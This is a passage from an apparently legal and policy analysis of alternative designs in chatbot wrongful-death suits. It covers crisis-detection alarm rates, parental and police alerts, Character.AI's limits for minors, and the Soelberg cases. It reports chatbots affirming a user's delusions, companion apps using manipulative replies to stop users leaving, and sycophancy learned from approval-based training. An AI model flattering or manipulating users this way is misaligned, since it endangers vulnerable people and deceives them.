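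The Tumbler Ridge case also shows how a company can detect a dangerous user but fail to alert someone who can help. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary wrote that the company had since relaxed its criteria for referral, so that a user need not mention a target, means and time, and that it would now refer the same account to the police.

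A plaintiff could therefore propose a lower referral threshold as the alternative design, which would require no new technology. In the Florida cases, Rule 407 may bar plaintiffs from using the relaxed criteria to prove a defect, because OpenAI adopted them after the shooting. But if OpenAI tells a jury that it could not have detected such a plan, it comes close to disputing feasibility, and the court could then admit the evidence.

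The dates are less of an obstacle for Mathias. Parental alerts had been available for about six months when he first mentioned suicide. Trusted Contact launched on 7 May 2026, after his death, and is open only to adults.

### How many alarms would be wrong

OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, but cautioned that small differences in measurement could change the figure considerably because such conversations are so rare. For the same reason, even an accurate detector will raise many false alarms.

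Suppose 1,500 of one million users, or 0.15 percent, are at risk, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Suppose also that human reviewers then confirm 90 percent of the true alarms and mistakenly confirm 5 percent of the false ones.

| Stage | People at risk | People not at risk | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | |
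| After the detector | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12.5% (about one in eight) |
| After human review | about 1,283 | about 499 | 72% |

Human review makes a great difference, but it is expensive. With 700 million weekly users, this detector would raise about eight million alarms a week. Spending five minutes on each would take more than 16,000 full-time reviewers. A company with a small team has to set a much higher threshold and so misses many people the software could have found. A plaintiff who proposes human review should say how many reviewers the design needs and what they would cost.

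OpenAI does not say in its descriptions of these systems how often its alarms are right. The best figures come from a study published in 2023, in which Akshay Swaminathan and colleagues tested a crisis detector on more than 100,000 messages that patients sent to an American telehealth provider in October 2022. It caught 98 percent of the crisis messages, and about two-thirds of its alarms were right. Specialists typically saw those messages within about ten minutes, down from nine hours. This is good evidence that detection with fast human review was feasible well before any of these deaths. However, patients' messages to a clinic are probably easier to classify than ChatGPT conversations, because few patients are writing fiction.

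Software that monitors schoolchildren has done worse. The Associated Press reported in 2025 on about 1,200 alerts that the monitoring company Gaggle had sent to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework.

Even a correct alarm identifies someone at risk, and most people at risk will not die by suicide. At the American rate of about 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about three in a million users would die by suicide in an average week. If all three were among the 1,500 people at risk, a perfect detector would still flag 500 people for each death. Many of the others would benefit from a friend's phone call, but sending police to all of them would be much harder to justify.

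### A helpline link

A helpline link is clearly feasible. OpenAI says its models have directed people who express suicidal intent to professional help since early 2023. Showing the link costs almost nothing and barely affects other users. A novelist who sees an unnecessary phone number can ignore it, and no stranger learns anything about the conversation. The burden would remain small even if half of the alarms, or even seven in eight, were false.

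Its weakness is causation. OpenAI says it directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so a family that proposes one more referral has to explain why that one would have worked. There is some evidence that helplines help those who call. In a 2007 study, Madelyn Gould and colleagues found that suicidal callers to American crisis lines became less suicidal during the call, and that their hopelessness and psychological pain continued to ease over the next few weeks. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have improved anyway, and it did not cover people who see a helpline number and do not call.

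A better proposal would be a referral that people are more likely to use. In a trial published in 2019, Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock tested an automated program that asked people in crisis what was stopping them from contacting a helpline, then responded to their worries. People given this program were 23 percent more likely to report using a crisis service than people given a plainer referral. A chatbot is well suited to this kind of conversation, and the trial took place years before ChatGPT existed.

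The number also has to work where the user lives. America's 988 line would have been no use to a boy in Lebanon, where a charity called Embrace runs a helpline. In February 2026, O'Leary promised to expand referrals to local services when OpenAI knows a user's location. Anthropic had added a crisis panel to Claude in late 2025. When a classifier detects a possible crisis, the panel directs users to helplines in their own country.

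The main danger is that the company can stop too early, once it has given a referral. A person who has already rejected a helpline number several times may take another as a brush-off, and the company may count it as a successful response. A helpline link is therefore a good minimum but a weak alternative design on its own, at least for a user who has already ignored it.

### An alert to a parent

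Parental alerts have a stronger connection to the harm in *Habib*. About four weeks passed between Mathias's first reported mention of suicide and his request to schedule the posts. An alert in March would have given his parents time to talk to him, find a doctor and watch him more closely. His father told reporters the family had never worried about the technology, which suggests a warning would have told them something new.

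But the same fact explains why OpenAI's existing alerts may not have helped. A parent has to link accounts first, and parents who see no danger are unlikely to do so. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the detector finds 95 percent of teenagers at risk, reviewers confirm 90 percent of those cases, and one teenager in ten has a linked parent. Alerts would then reach the parents of fewer than nine in every 100 teenagers at risk. Detecting every teenager at risk would add less than one to that number, while doubling the share of linked accounts would double it.

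The better alternative design therefore turns alerts on by default for minors. OpenAI could, for instance, require a parent's contact details before a teenager can have long personal conversations. The Tesla driver whose son set her car in motion was in a similar position, because she had never heard of a setting that might have prevented the accident. In a risk-benefit case, the family can ask the jury whether a reasonable maker would have left parents to find such a setting themselves.

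That design depends on knowing which users are minors. In *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته*, the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI reports that Habib's family blames ChatGPT for failing to intervene although, they say, it knew he was a minor. If his age was in OpenAI's records, the company could hardly argue that it could not tell whose parents to contact. If he had given a false age, the family would also have to show that age checks would have caught it.

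Other companies' products are evidence that such alerts are feasible. Bark, an American monitoring app, was alerting parents to signs of self-harm in children's messages years before ChatGPT appeared. Meta announced in February 2026 that Instagram would notify parents in some countries when a teenager repeatedly searched for terms about suicide, and said it was working on similar alerts for conversations with its AI. These services also show that a company can warn a parent without sharing everything the child wrote.

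Encouraging evidence suggests that involving adults can save lives, though it comes from a programme much more intensive than a text message. Cheryl King and colleagues studied 448 teenagers hospitalised because of suicide risk. Half of them nominated caring adults, who received training and regular calls from staff while they supported the teenager. After 11 to 14 years, two people in that group had died, compared with 13 in the group that received only the usual care. The numbers are small, but they support alerting an adult whom the young person trusts and telling that adult what to do.

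The adult who can help is not always a parent. An alert to a parent could increase the danger for a teenager who has a violent father, or who has told only the chatbot that he is gay. OpenAI reduces this risk by withholding the conversation, but a worried or angry parent may demand to see it. A sensible alert system would let teenagers nominate a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and let reviewers alert that person instead when a message suggests danger at home.

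Alerts can also make people less candid. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber surveyed therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. They reported in 2020 that 70 percent of these clients gave fear of practical consequences, such as being sent to hospital, as a reason. Teenagers who know that a chatbot may contact their parents might similarly hide their thoughts, lie about their age or move to another app. Some would then lose a chance of help. This harm is hard to measure because the company never sees the messages that people decide not to write.

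OpenAI may also raise privacy in its defence. Tech Justice Law lists invasion of privacy among the claims in *Habib* and two suits filed with it, which is in some tension with a complaint that the company should have told others about a user's messages. The plaintiffs can consistently argue both, since a short warning to a parent discloses far less information than a company might take for its own purposes. For a minor, a default parental alert is probably the best of the handoff designs, because a false alarm harms a family far less than a missed warning.

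An adult plaintiff can't use it. Trusted Contact respects adults' choices, but it protects only people who have someone to nominate and set it up before a crisis. The family of an isolated adult would have to argue that ChatGPT should have offered the feature more actively, perhaps at the first signs of distress.

### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn invites comparison with therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill a woman he did not name but whom the psychologist could easily have identified. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned Poddar, decided he was rational and released him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

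Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a potential victim once they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim or calling the police. This duty overrides confidentiality because, as the court wrote, "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Justice Tobriner wrote the opinion and, two years later, the opinion in *Barker*.

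The words "should have determined" help the Florida plaintiffs because they make it harder for a defendant to avoid liability by saying it did not know. But the court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist knows the patient, is trained to assess danger and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and no clinical relationship with any of them, though it does have a far more complete record of what they said and can search it in seconds.

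California courts have also limited the duty. In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), the county released a young offender who had threatened to kill some child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn local parents, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. A threat against a university campus raises a similar problem, though it is easier to call the campus police than to warn a whole neighbourhood.

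The analogy is weaker still for self-harm. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), parents sued a psychiatrist who had not told them about their daughter's suicidal tendencies. A California appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to people who are a danger only to themselves. The Habibs would therefore do better to rely on the product's design than on a therapist's duty to warn. Their son was a minor, which gives parents a stronger reason to be told.

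The plaintiffs in the Florida suits face less favorable state law than they would in California. A Florida appeals court declined to adopt the *Tarasoff* duty in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence. The legislature has since required psychiatrists to tell the police about certain specific and imminent threats, but OpenAI is not a psychiatrist. The company seems to have the better argument against a claim based only on failure to warn.

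The plaintiffs do not have to rely on *Tarasoff* alone. They allege that ChatGPT helped with the planning, which is different from blaming a bystander for staying silent. Florida also allows people injured by a defective product to bring strict liability claims even if they never bought or used it. In such a claim, the lack of a detector or referral system could itself be the defect. This avoids an awkward result under *Tarasoff*, where a company might reduce its legal risk by not looking for threats at all.

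There is some evidence that duties to warn can backfire. In a 2014 article, Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted such duties and estimated that mandatory ones raised homicides by about 5 percent. Edwards attributed the increase to patients becoming less willing to confide in therapists, or therapists becoming less willing to treat dangerous patients. One statistical study cannot settle the matter, and chatbot users may react differently from patients, but the finding is a reason not to assume that more warnings always improve safety.

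### A call to the police

OpenAI had a procedure for police referrals by June 2025, so such referrals were probably feasible when the Florida shooting took place. Identifying the users who are planning a shooting is harder. Suppose 70 of 700 million users were planning one in a given week, and a detector caught 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 67 of the planners and about 700,000 other people, so only about one flag in 10,500 would be correct. Reviewers could discard most of the false alarms, but they would have to be extraordinarily accurate before the police could visit everyone who remained.

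If the gunman's questions looked like those of hunters, students and crime writers, these figures support OpenAI's argument that it could not have known. They matter much less if he described his intentions or asked a series of questions that made sense only as a plan. Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting* (2026) quotes the objection that there was "nothing in place to prevent that from happening". To make that objection more specific, the plaintiffs will need to show which message should have caused alarm and what a trained reviewer would have concluded from it.

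They also have to prove that a call would have helped. A month before the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, a caller warned the FBI about the future gunman, but the bureau never passed the tip to its local office. In *Tarasoff*, the police detained Poddar and then released him. But after Parkland, Florida passed a law that lets police ask a judge to remove guns from a dangerous person. A warning weeks before the Florida State attack could have given police time to use that law.

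A mistaken call to the police can do serious damage. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a University of Minnesota law journal article discussing a law that would make AI companies report threats, warns that the arrival of police may startle people and escalate the situation. It recommends that experts screen the messages first. That would reduce the number of mistaken visits but not the danger of each one. Around a fifth of the people American police have shot dead in the past decade had signs of mental illness, according to The Washington Post's database.

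The case for calling the police is weaker when a user is at risk of suicide than when a user threatens others. Fewer than 2 percent of contacts with America's 988 crisis line lead to an emergency dispatch, according to the line, although everyone who calls reaches a trained counsellor. It would be hard to defend a chatbot design as safer if it sent police more readily than a crisis line does.

A visit may lead to involuntary hospital admission, which can also do harm. In a 2025 study of such admissions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy looked at patients whom some doctors would have admitted and others would not. Admission roughly doubled these patients' chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. The finding does not apply to people in such clear danger that any doctor would admit them, but false and doubtful alarms would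 mostly involve borderline cases.

Emergency care can also help. In a 2018 study, Barbara Stanley and colleagues examined emergency departments at American veterans' hospitals where staff helped suicidal patients write a plan for the next crisis and telephoned them after they went home. Over six months, these patients had about 45 percent fewer episodes of suicidal behaviour than patients who received the usual care. The benefit seems to come from the plan and the calls, and a chatbot company cannot arrange either by calling the police.

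In *Habib*, an emergency call would also have had to reach the right service in Lebanon. OpenAI agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police only in February 2026, after Canadian ministers asked for them. The family's proposal would be more convincing if it involved emergency services only when the danger was immediate and no parent could be reached. When OpenAI launched parental controls, it said it was working on a procedure for that situation.

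The Florida plaintiffs cannot propose alerting a parent or helpline, since the people in danger were strangers. Their case for a police referral will depend heavily on OpenAI's records, which should show whether any classifier flagged the gunman's messages before 17 April 2025 and whether anybody read them. Observer Local News reports that OpenAI says that, after the shooting, it identified an account it believed to be the suspect's and shared information with the police. If the software had flagged the account earlier, the company would find it much harder to argue that it could not have known.

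## Character.AI's limits for minors: caps on time and access

A session limit only requires the app to count minutes, whereas an alert to a parent or the police depends on software recognising that a conversation is dangerous. Character.AI capped minors' daily time on the app in late 2025 and closed open-ended chat to them a few weeks later.

### From a two-hour cap to no open-ended chat

Character.AI announced its limits for minors on 29 October 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, reported that under-18s could at first chat for two hours a day, that this allowance would shrink over the following weeks, and that their open-ended chats would end by 25 November. The change affected about 10 percent of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company said that people who used the app on a given day spent an average of 70 to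 80 minutes on it, so the initial two-hour cap probably did not restrict a typical teenager's use.

Before that, the company used milder measures. In December 2024, two months after Megan Garcia sued, it announced that all users would get a reminder after an hour of chat, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. It also gave teenagers a separate, more restrictive model.

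The company explained the stricter policy by citing questions from regulators and the press about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Repeating those questions is hardly an admission. But they concern possible harm from the product's format rather than from any particular sentence, which is close to how Judge Conway described a design defect in Garcia's case.

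Teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to eSafety's *Character.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator. The main substitute for open chats is Stories, in which a user picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as a structured plot unfolds (YPulse, *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens*). Teenagers can also reread their old chats. In a suit against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General objects that the restriction was "not a complete ban" and that other features the office considers harmful remain open to minors.

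Character.AI combined its own model with outside tools to identify minors, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that the model's signals include the type of character a user chooses. When the model predicts that someone is under 18, the account moves to the restricted version at once. PiunikaWeb adds that an adult can return by sending a selfie to Persona, a verification company, and then a government ID if the selfie is inconclusive. Internet Matters, a British online safety group, notes that anyone can still open an account as a 13- to 17-year-old without a check. This matters little because such an account has no open-ended chat. It is harder to detect a 15-year-old who claims to be 25 and whose behaviour does not reveal their age.

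### A year later

Nobody appears to have published figures comparing minors' use of the app, or harm to them, before and after November 2025. Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that the website had about 184 million visits a month at the time of the change, but that total covers all ages.

The bankruptcy filings do not isolate the effect of the limits. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company's computing spending fell from $10 million a month in 2025 to about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, for a total of $56.1 million in those eight months. Fewer teenage conversations may explain some of that fall, but Colin Adams, the chief executive, attributed it to cheaper chips and a switch to models released by other developers.

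There is little evidence that protecting minors caused Character.AI's bankruptcy, though a defence lawyer could argue that it did. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs but also said the business would have been unsustainable without them. The company's revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, about half of what it was spending on computing alone in 2025.

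In October 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI's restriction on minors misses those the company fails to identify, that users can get around it, and that a buyer could drop it "at any time". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists the conditions they want, including age checks that do not rely only on the birth date a user enters. A company backed by an investment fund has since won the auction for the app. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) promises that no under-18 accounts will pass to the buyer. That promise can cover only the accounts the company has identified as belonging to minors, and the states believe it has classified many minors' data as adults' data. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)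 reports that 42 attorneys general have objected to the terms, and a judge will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

### Four designs

Character.AI's measures are easy to run together, but they ask very different things of a user.

| Design | What happens | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | A message suggests a pause, and the user can dismiss it | TikTok's screen-time prompts |
| Forced break | The chat locks for a set period and then reopens | South Korea's night-time block on online games for under-16s, from 2011 |
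| Daily cap | The chat locks until the next day once the user reaches a total | China's 90-minute weekday limit on minors' online gaming, from 2019 |
| Exclusion by age | Minors cannot use the feature at all | Online gambling sites |

None of the four required new research. Instagram was already testing selfie-based age checks in 2022, so Character Technologies could probably have built any of them before Sewell Setzer downloaded its app in April 2023. A company would gain little by disputing feasibility. The argument will be about whether a limit would have helped and how much it would have burdened everyone else.

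### Heavy use and loneliness

Lawyers are most likely to cite a four-week trial that Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published in 2025. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any subject the person chose). By the end, people who had used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

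This last finding, which seems to support a cap, is only a correlation, because participants decided for themselves how much to chat beyond the minimum. Heavy use may have made people lonely, but lonely people may also have chatted more, in which case locking the chat would leave them just as lonely. The conditions that the researchers did assign had small and mixed effects. For example, people assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than people who could choose any subject.

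The trial also provides little evidence about the amounts of use in the lawsuits. Participants used the chatbot for an average of just over five minutes a day, so a two-hour cap would have interrupted almost nobody. All participants were adults, and every group had access to the chatbot.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano's 2025 study came closer to the right question by randomising whether people used a companion chatbot at all. For ten minutes a day over three weeks, 183 adults either talked to a chatbot or played word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned about 300 new students at a Canadian university to exchange daily texts with a chatbot or with another student, or to write a short diary entry. After two weeks, the students who texted a person were less lonely, while texting the chatbot reduced loneliness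 no more than writing the diary did.

Both results are better evidence about ten minutes of use a day than about three hours, and neither study recruited people in crisis. A company could still use them to argue that ordinary use is harmless. The Canadian result also suggests that the effect of a cap depends on what teenagers do with the freed time. They may well benefit if they spend it with friends, but may not if they move to another app.

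### What limits have done on other apps

Researchers have not tested a cap on chatbot use directly, so the nearest evidence comes from social media and games. That evidence suggests that reminders do little to reduce use. In 2023 TikTok gave under-18s a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which was effectively a reminder because they could continue past it by entering a code. According to internal documents that became public during a lawsuit by Kentucky, a test of the feature reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107.

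Reminders may work even less well in companion chatbots, because the character can argue against them. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found in 2025 that popular companion apps answered 37 percent of goodbyes with a manipulative reply, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments on adults that randomised the reply, the most effective tactics increased engagement after the goodbye up to 14-fold. A reminder alone, which California already requires every three hours for minors, would therefore be a weak alternative design, and a plaintiff who proposes one should also propose training the characters to let users leave without manipulation.

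Users cannot dismiss a forced break, but it may not weaken their urge to continue. Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues reported in 2016 that students playing simulated blackjack craved the game more after an eight-minute break than those who kept playing. Although gambling differs from conversation, someone interrupted during an emotional exchange might react similarly. A longer overnight break would at least protect sleep, and it would be easier to explain to users than a lock that appears mid-sentence.

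The evidence for daily caps is better. In 2018 Melissa Hunt and colleagues randomly assigned 143 American students either to carry on as usual or to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each per day. After three weeks the limited group reported less loneliness and depression. The random assignment supports a causal claim, although the students knew which group they were in and rated their own moods. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 adults and gave a random subset a tool for setting their own limits. The tool cut their use of the most tempting apps by about 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent.

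These were volunteers, and many wanted to use their phones less. China's 2019 limit on gaming by minors was compulsory, and it is a less encouraging precedent. David Zendle and colleagues analysed about seven billion hours of play from before and after the limit and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell. They could not tell minors from adults in the data, so they may have missed an effect among minors. Children may also have borrowed their parents' accounts.

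How much a time cap would have helped a particular person depends on how they used the chatbot. Adam Raine's parents allege that his use peaked at 650 messages a day. If each message took 20 seconds to write or read, that was over three and a half hours a day, and a two-hour cap would have cut it by more than 40 percent. Sewell Setzer's last exchange, as his mother's complaint describes it, was only a few messages long and would have fitted within any cap. His family would have had to argue that a limit in the preceding months would have kept him from becoming so attached to the chatbot.

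Cutting off an attached user has its own dangers. Before Character.AI ended the chats, Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at Berkeley, warned that some teenagers might be at risk of self-harm when they lost access, KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported. The company replied that it was phasing the chats out, with advance notice and lists of mental health resources. Nolan reported that Meetali Jain, who represents several families suing Character.AI, raised a similar concern about suddenly disabling access, and defence lawyers may well quote her.

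The daily cap looks more useful as a way of tapering use than as a permanent limit. A family could propose a design that reduces a heavy user's hours over several weeks and notifies a parent. That would answer most of the objection about suddenly losing access, and Character.AI's schedule shows that it could be done.

### What mistakes about age cost

A cap or an exclusion for minors works only if the app can identify which users are minors, while a reminder can go to everyone. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, tested six programs that estimate age from a photograph. On a set of visa photographs, the best program had an average error of about 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years for the best program in 2014.

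If errors of that size follow a bell curve around a person's true age, about 30 percent of 16-year-olds would appear to be 18 or over, and about 30 percent of 20-year-olds would appear to be under 18. Requiring an ID from anyone who looks younger than 25 would reduce the share of 16-year-olds who pass on a selfie to about 1 percent, but it would also send nearly four in five 22-year-olds to the ID check. Age-check companies report smaller errors for teenagers, so the true figures may be better, but catching more minors by raising the cutoff would still mean asking more adults for ID.

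Predicting age from behaviour avoids asking everyone for a photograph. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* says its system uses signals such as the age of the account and the times of day when someone is active, but gives no error rate. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. If Character.AI's model had the same error rate, about 240,000 of its roughly two million minors would have kept their open-ended chats. If it also wrongly classified 5 percent of its 18 million adults as minors, 900,000 people would have had to prove their age.

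Most of those adults can verify their age with a selfie in a few minutes. But some have no suitable ID, and others will reasonably refuse to give one to a company that also holds their most intimate conversations. Discord, a messaging service, admits that its age estimates put "a small percent of accounts" in the wrong group. In October 2025 it disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor may have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age.

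Mistakes about age also do more harm under some designs than others. An adult mistaken for a minor loses some chat time under a daily cap but the whole feature under an exclusion. A minor mistaken for an adult gets no protection from either limit, and may be the one most determined to keep chatting. This is a good argument for pairing any limit on minors with safeguards that cover all ages.

Age estimation matters less where someone else already knows the user's age. According to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, a North Carolina couple say that Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew their 13-year-old daughter into a dangerous obsession on a school laptop. The school knew its pupils' ages. If the parents' account is right, Google could hardly argue that it would have had to scan thousands of adult faces to limit a 13-year-old's access.

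Even a perfect age check can't control where excluded teenagers go next. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) warns that they may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. If half of Character.AI's teenagers moved to a worse service, the benefit to the rest might not offset the harm to those who moved. This is a serious argument against exclusion, but a company can't easily defend a dangerous product by saying that its rivals sell worse ones.

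### When an alternative is a different product

A defendant can also argue that barring teenagers from a chatbot takes the product away from them instead of making it safer for them. The reasonable alternative design test requires a better design of the product they used, and courts have sometimes refused to accept a different product as an alternative design.

In Hosford v. BRK Brands (2016), a family sued the maker of a smoke alarm after a four-year-old girl died in a fire. The alarm had one type of sensor, and the family proposed a model with two as the alternative design. The Alabama Supreme Court held that the two-sensor alarm was a different and more expensive product, not an alternative design. New York's highest court reached a similar result about cigarettes in Adamo v. Brown & Williamson (2008). The plaintiffs had proposed cigarettes with less tar and nicotine but had not shown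 that smokers would find them as satisfying. A chatbot company could similarly argue that restricting open-ended conversation would take away what its users come for.

The strength of this objection depends on how broadly a court defines the product. The comments to section 2(b) give the example of a toy gun that injures children by firing hard pellets. If the court defines the product as a toy gun, a gun that fires soft pellets or water is a reasonable alternative. If the court decides that buyers want the realism of hard pellets, there is no alternative, but the plaintiff can still argue that the gun is manifestly unreasonable. A company would be open to that argument if it insisted that an unlimited, human-like companion was the whole point of its product for 14-year-olds.

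The objection fails against the milder designs because Character.AI with a reminder, an overnight break or a two-hour cap is still the same product, just as a saw with a guard is still a saw. A daily cap makes the product less useful to its heaviest users, but a court can weigh that loss as it would any other loss of usefulness.

Whether excluding minors counts as an alternative design is a closer question. The best argument that it does is that makers often design products to keep some people out. A child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle keeps toddlers out and barely changes the product for adults. In Phillips v. Cricket Lighters (2003), a two-year-old had started a fatal fire with a lighter that had no child-resistant feature, and the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let the negligence claim over its design continue. By the same reasoning, an age check is a feature the chatbot lacked, and adding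 one would leave the product unchanged for the other 90 percent of users.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that a toddler gets nothing useful from a lighter. Teenagers use chatbots to practise languages, write stories and talk about things they would not tell a parent, and a risk-utility test has to count what they lose. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from the digital rights group Public Knowledge, argues that a modified version for minors is better than shutting them out. OpenAI has taken that approach since August 2026. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the service automatically moves users it estimates to be under 18 to a version with stronger protections and features to promote healthy use. In October, however, Common Sense Media rated the teen version an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis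 to a helpline or a professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. A modified version keeps more of the benefit than excluding minors does, but its safety depends on the underlying model.

Designs aimed at minors do not protect adults. Jain noted that the features she blames for emotional dependence also affect people over 18, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported similar doubts about whether an age limit addressed chatbots' broader harms. A compulsory cap on adults would be hard to justify because most of them come to no harm. An adult plaintiff might instead propose a limit that users set for themselves and cannot cancel mid-conversation. The trial by Allcott and his colleagues provides some support for this design.

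For a minor, the most defensible alternative design may be the one Character.AI itself adopted, provided that the plaintiff describes it accurately. Teenagers kept their accounts and the characters, but Stories replaced open-ended chat. Because this design removes one feature for one group of users, it is much harder to dismiss as a different product than a ban would be. Someone harmed before November 2025 would still have to overcome Rule 407 to present the change to a federal jury.

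## The Soelberg suits and a less agreeable chatbot

A session limit restricts how long a person can talk to a chatbot but doesn't change its replies. Some plaintiffs complain that the chatbot agreed with almost anything users told it, so the safer design they need is a model trained to agree less. Two suits over the same deaths in Greenwich, Connecticut, raise this issue most directly. In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself.

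Soelberg had posted hours of video of himself scrolling through his conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the chatbot's replies in these videos tell him he is sane and has a divine mission, and support his belief in a conspiracy against him. His mother's estate alleges that the chatbot also called her printer a surveillance device and supported his belief that she had tried to poison him.

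The public chats contain no discussion of killing her or himself, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full record. In its first statement, OpenAI said it would review the filings and was improving how ChatGPT recognises distress, but it did not address the merits.

### Two estates in two courts

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco Superior Court on 11 December 2025. It was the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide. Adams had never used ChatGPT, but that does not defeat her estate's claim. In Elmore v. American Motors (1969) the California Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders, who have no chance to inspect a product or decline to buy it.

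Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's own estate, sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on 29 December. In March 2026 OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit, arguing that the state case covered the same ground. It relied on the Colorado River doctrine, which lets a federal court defer to a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances.

On 13 April, Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue in it (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). His main reason was that the two deaths raise different questions: whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions and violence towards others, and whether it caused Soelberg's by encouraging delusions and self-harm (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide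 tied to ChatGPT*). He also rejected OpenAI's complaint of "forum shopping" (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

Seeborg ruled only that the federal case could continue alongside the state one. He did not decide whether GPT-4o's design was defective, whether it caused either death, or whether ChatGPT is a product.

His distinction between the two harms affects the choice of alternative design. A model that questioned Soelberg's delusions could have helped both him and his mother, since the same beliefs allegedly led to both deaths. A self-harm classifier might have missed messages about printers and conspiracies.

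The Adams suit is now one of the coordinated California cases, although the bank opposed coordination. At a hearing on 24 July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers said they expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Neither court appears to have ruled on the design claims.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report that the states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to build dependency. The suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, so the states may not need to propose a better model.

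### How training on approval produces agreement

Sycophancy comes largely from the way developers score replies in post-training. They show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They then use many thousands of these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which replies people will like, and use its predictions as the scores.

People like to hear that they are right, and often cannot tell when a confident reply is wrong. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, analysed 15,000 comparisons between pairs of replies and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's beliefs. The team also tested a reward model on popular misconceptions. For the hardest ones, it scored a well-written sycophantic reply above a helpful correction almost half the time.

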